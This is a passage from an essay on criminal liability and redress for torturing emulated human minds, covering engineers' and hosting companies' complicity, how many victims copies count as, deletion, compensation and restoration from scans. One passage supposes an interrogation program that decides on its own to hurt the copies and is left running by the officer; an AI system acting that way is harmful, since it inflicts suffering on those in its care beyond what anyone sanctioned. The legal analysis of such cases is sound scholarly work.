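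An engineer who writes his interrogation program, knowing what it is for, resembles Eyad A. because she delivers the victims and leaves before the torture starts. If she improves the program every week to get more answers, prosecutors could call her a co-perpetrator. If she is charged with aiding the crime instead, the rules differ between courts. The Rome Statute requires a helper to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and she could say her purpose was to earn a salary. In Germany, her knowledge could be enough. She might plead duress if State A had threatened her, but judges who expected Eyad A. to fake a sprained ankle to avoid taking part would presumably ask why she had not introduced a bug.

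Another engineer, who wrote the general emulation software years earlier for hospitals, should not be guilty of anything.

Carlson describes a test that judges at the International Criminal Court have used, under which people jointly control a crime if they share a common plan and each has an essential task and could frustrate the crime by not doing it. The hosting company could have stopped the operation by switching off the machines, but a company that only sold computing time had no common plan with the officer. If its managers learned what he was doing and kept selling him computing time, they would have helped him knowingly. German criminal law punishes only human beings, so a court there would have to try the managers, while in France or the Netherlands the company itself could be a defendant.

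Kvočka's case shows that judges might convict people for knowing about terrible conditions and failing to relieve them. Under that standard, every technician who noticed something odd on the servers could be at risk. State C would do better to limit liability to people who knew and had the authority to act, because otherwise technicians will learn to avoid looking for signs of abuse.

The hardest case is a program that decides on its own to hurt the copies. Command responsibility doesn't cover the officer, because under current law a program can't commit a crime for him to be held responsible for. Prosecutors would do better to treat the program as the officer's tool. Anwar R. was guilty even though he left the methods to his staff, because he knew which methods they used. An officer does much the same if he tells a program to get answers, sees from the first results that it causes pain,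 and lets it continue.

If nobody foresaw what the program would do, nobody is guilty of torture. State C could cover such cases by making it a lesser offence to run emulated minds under an automated system without checking how the system treats them.

### One victim or a thousand

Judges in State C would have to decide whether the officer tortured one person or 1,000. This table uses the Dakar rate for torture survivors.

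| | If the copies are one person | If they are 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Torture charges | One victim, tortured many times | Up to 1,000 charges, or one charge with 1,000 victims |
| Crime against humanity, with the copies as the population attacked | Almost impossible | Possible |
| Deleting 999 copies and keeping one | No killing | Up to 999 killings |
| Compensation | 15 million CFA francs, about €23,000 | 15 billion CFA francs, about €23 million |

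The larger award would be nearly a fifth of what the Dakar court ordered for all of Habré's named victims.

How much the number of victims affects the sentence depends on the country. In Germany a single murder already brings life imprisonment, and judges there treated 4,000 cases of torture as parts of one crime. In the United States a court can add sentences together, so 1,000 victims could mean a term of thousands of years. Even if the court counted only one victim, a judge could punish the officer more severely because the torture had lasted for 1,000 sessions. The number of victims therefore matters more for the charges and the compensation than for the length of his prison term.

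Counting 1,000 victims seems right for the torture charges. No copy feels what is done to another, and stopping one interrogation does not help the other 999. A defendant who tortured identical twins would have tortured two people, and the copies diverge as soon as he treats them differently. The question is harder if he runs several copies through the same experience. Nick Bostrom (2006) argues in *Quantity of Experience* that two brains in the same conscious state produce two experiences, so two such copies in pain would mean twice as much pain. Some philosophers think running an identical process again adds no further experience.

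Deletion is less clear. Suppose an officer deletes a copy that has run for a month, but a file saved an hour earlier survives. One could say that the officer killed someone, or that the copy lost an hour, as a patient might under anaesthetic. If only the original scan survives, the whole month is lost, and killing is a better description. Judges might have to draw a somewhat arbitrary line between an hour and a month.

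Resetting the copies every evening makes the number of victims even less certain. If each day's session counts as a separate mind, 1,000 copies reset daily for 30 days make 30,000 victims. The defence would argue that there were only 1,000, because the server never ran more than that many copies at once. The Koblenz judges counted the people who passed through the cells rather than the cells' capacity, but those prisoners were already different people when they arrived, whereas the copies all start from the same file.

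If the officer had wiped his logs, prosecutors could use the Koblenz method to estimate the number of sessions, though not the number of people. They could work out from the electricity bills how many copies the servers had been running, divide the total running time by the average length of a session, and reduce the result to allow for error.

Compensation needs a different rule from punishment, because a digital mind can be copied after the crime. If each mind that remembers the torture gets 15 million francs, whoever controls one surviving copy could duplicate it nine times before the hearing and claim 150 million. A court could prevent this by basing the number of awards on how many victims existed when the torture stopped, and letting later duplicates share a single award. That would be unfair to a duplicate that somebody else made without its consent, but paying for every duplicate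 would give people a reason to make more minds that remember being tortured.

### Redress for a mind that can be restored

Under Article 14 of the Convention, a torture victim has a right to redress, including "as full rehabilitation as possible". UN guidelines of 2005 add restitution, which means returning the victim to the situation they were in before the violation. Human survivors can't be restored in this way. One co-plaintiff in the Koblenz trial needed surgery after what the guards did to him and still had nightmares, and another was still in treatment and could not work.

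Restitution could almost literally return an emulated mind to its state before the torture. If the scan survives, a technician could restart it, and it would have no memory of the interrogation. This would not undo the pain, which happened whether or not anyone remembers it, though the officer's lawyers might argue that it undoes the harm and should shorten his sentence. The officer had also been restarting the mind from the scan every evening for his own convenience, which counts against that argument.

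Restoring the scan also might not help the copy that suffered. If the technician starts the scan on another machine, he creates a new, healthy mind and leaves the tortured one unchanged. If he then deletes the tortured one, he may be killing the victim. The copy might still choose this, as a person might accept a treatment that erased several terrible years. A court should probably allow it if an independent guardian is satisfied that the copy understands the choice, but the court should wait until the copy has given evidence, because the restored mind won't remember the abuse.

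Other copies will refuse. One may have spent months in the cell working out what it believes, or may want to remember so that it can testify against the officer's superiors. It would need something closer to ordinary rehabilitation, perhaps with treatment unavailable to humans, such as softening one memory and leaving the rest. Experts would have to try this on the copy itself or on a duplicate, which would then also be a patient.

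A copy would need money mainly to pay for being run. A court could order the private operator to pay for a fixed number of years on a secure machine, or to transfer his servers to a trust that runs them for the victims. The court would also need to specify how fast the copy may run, since a hundred years of experience might take one year on a fast machine or a century on a slow one.

The judgment should also order the officer to hand over or destroy every file he controls, because no payment would protect a copy while he still had the scan.
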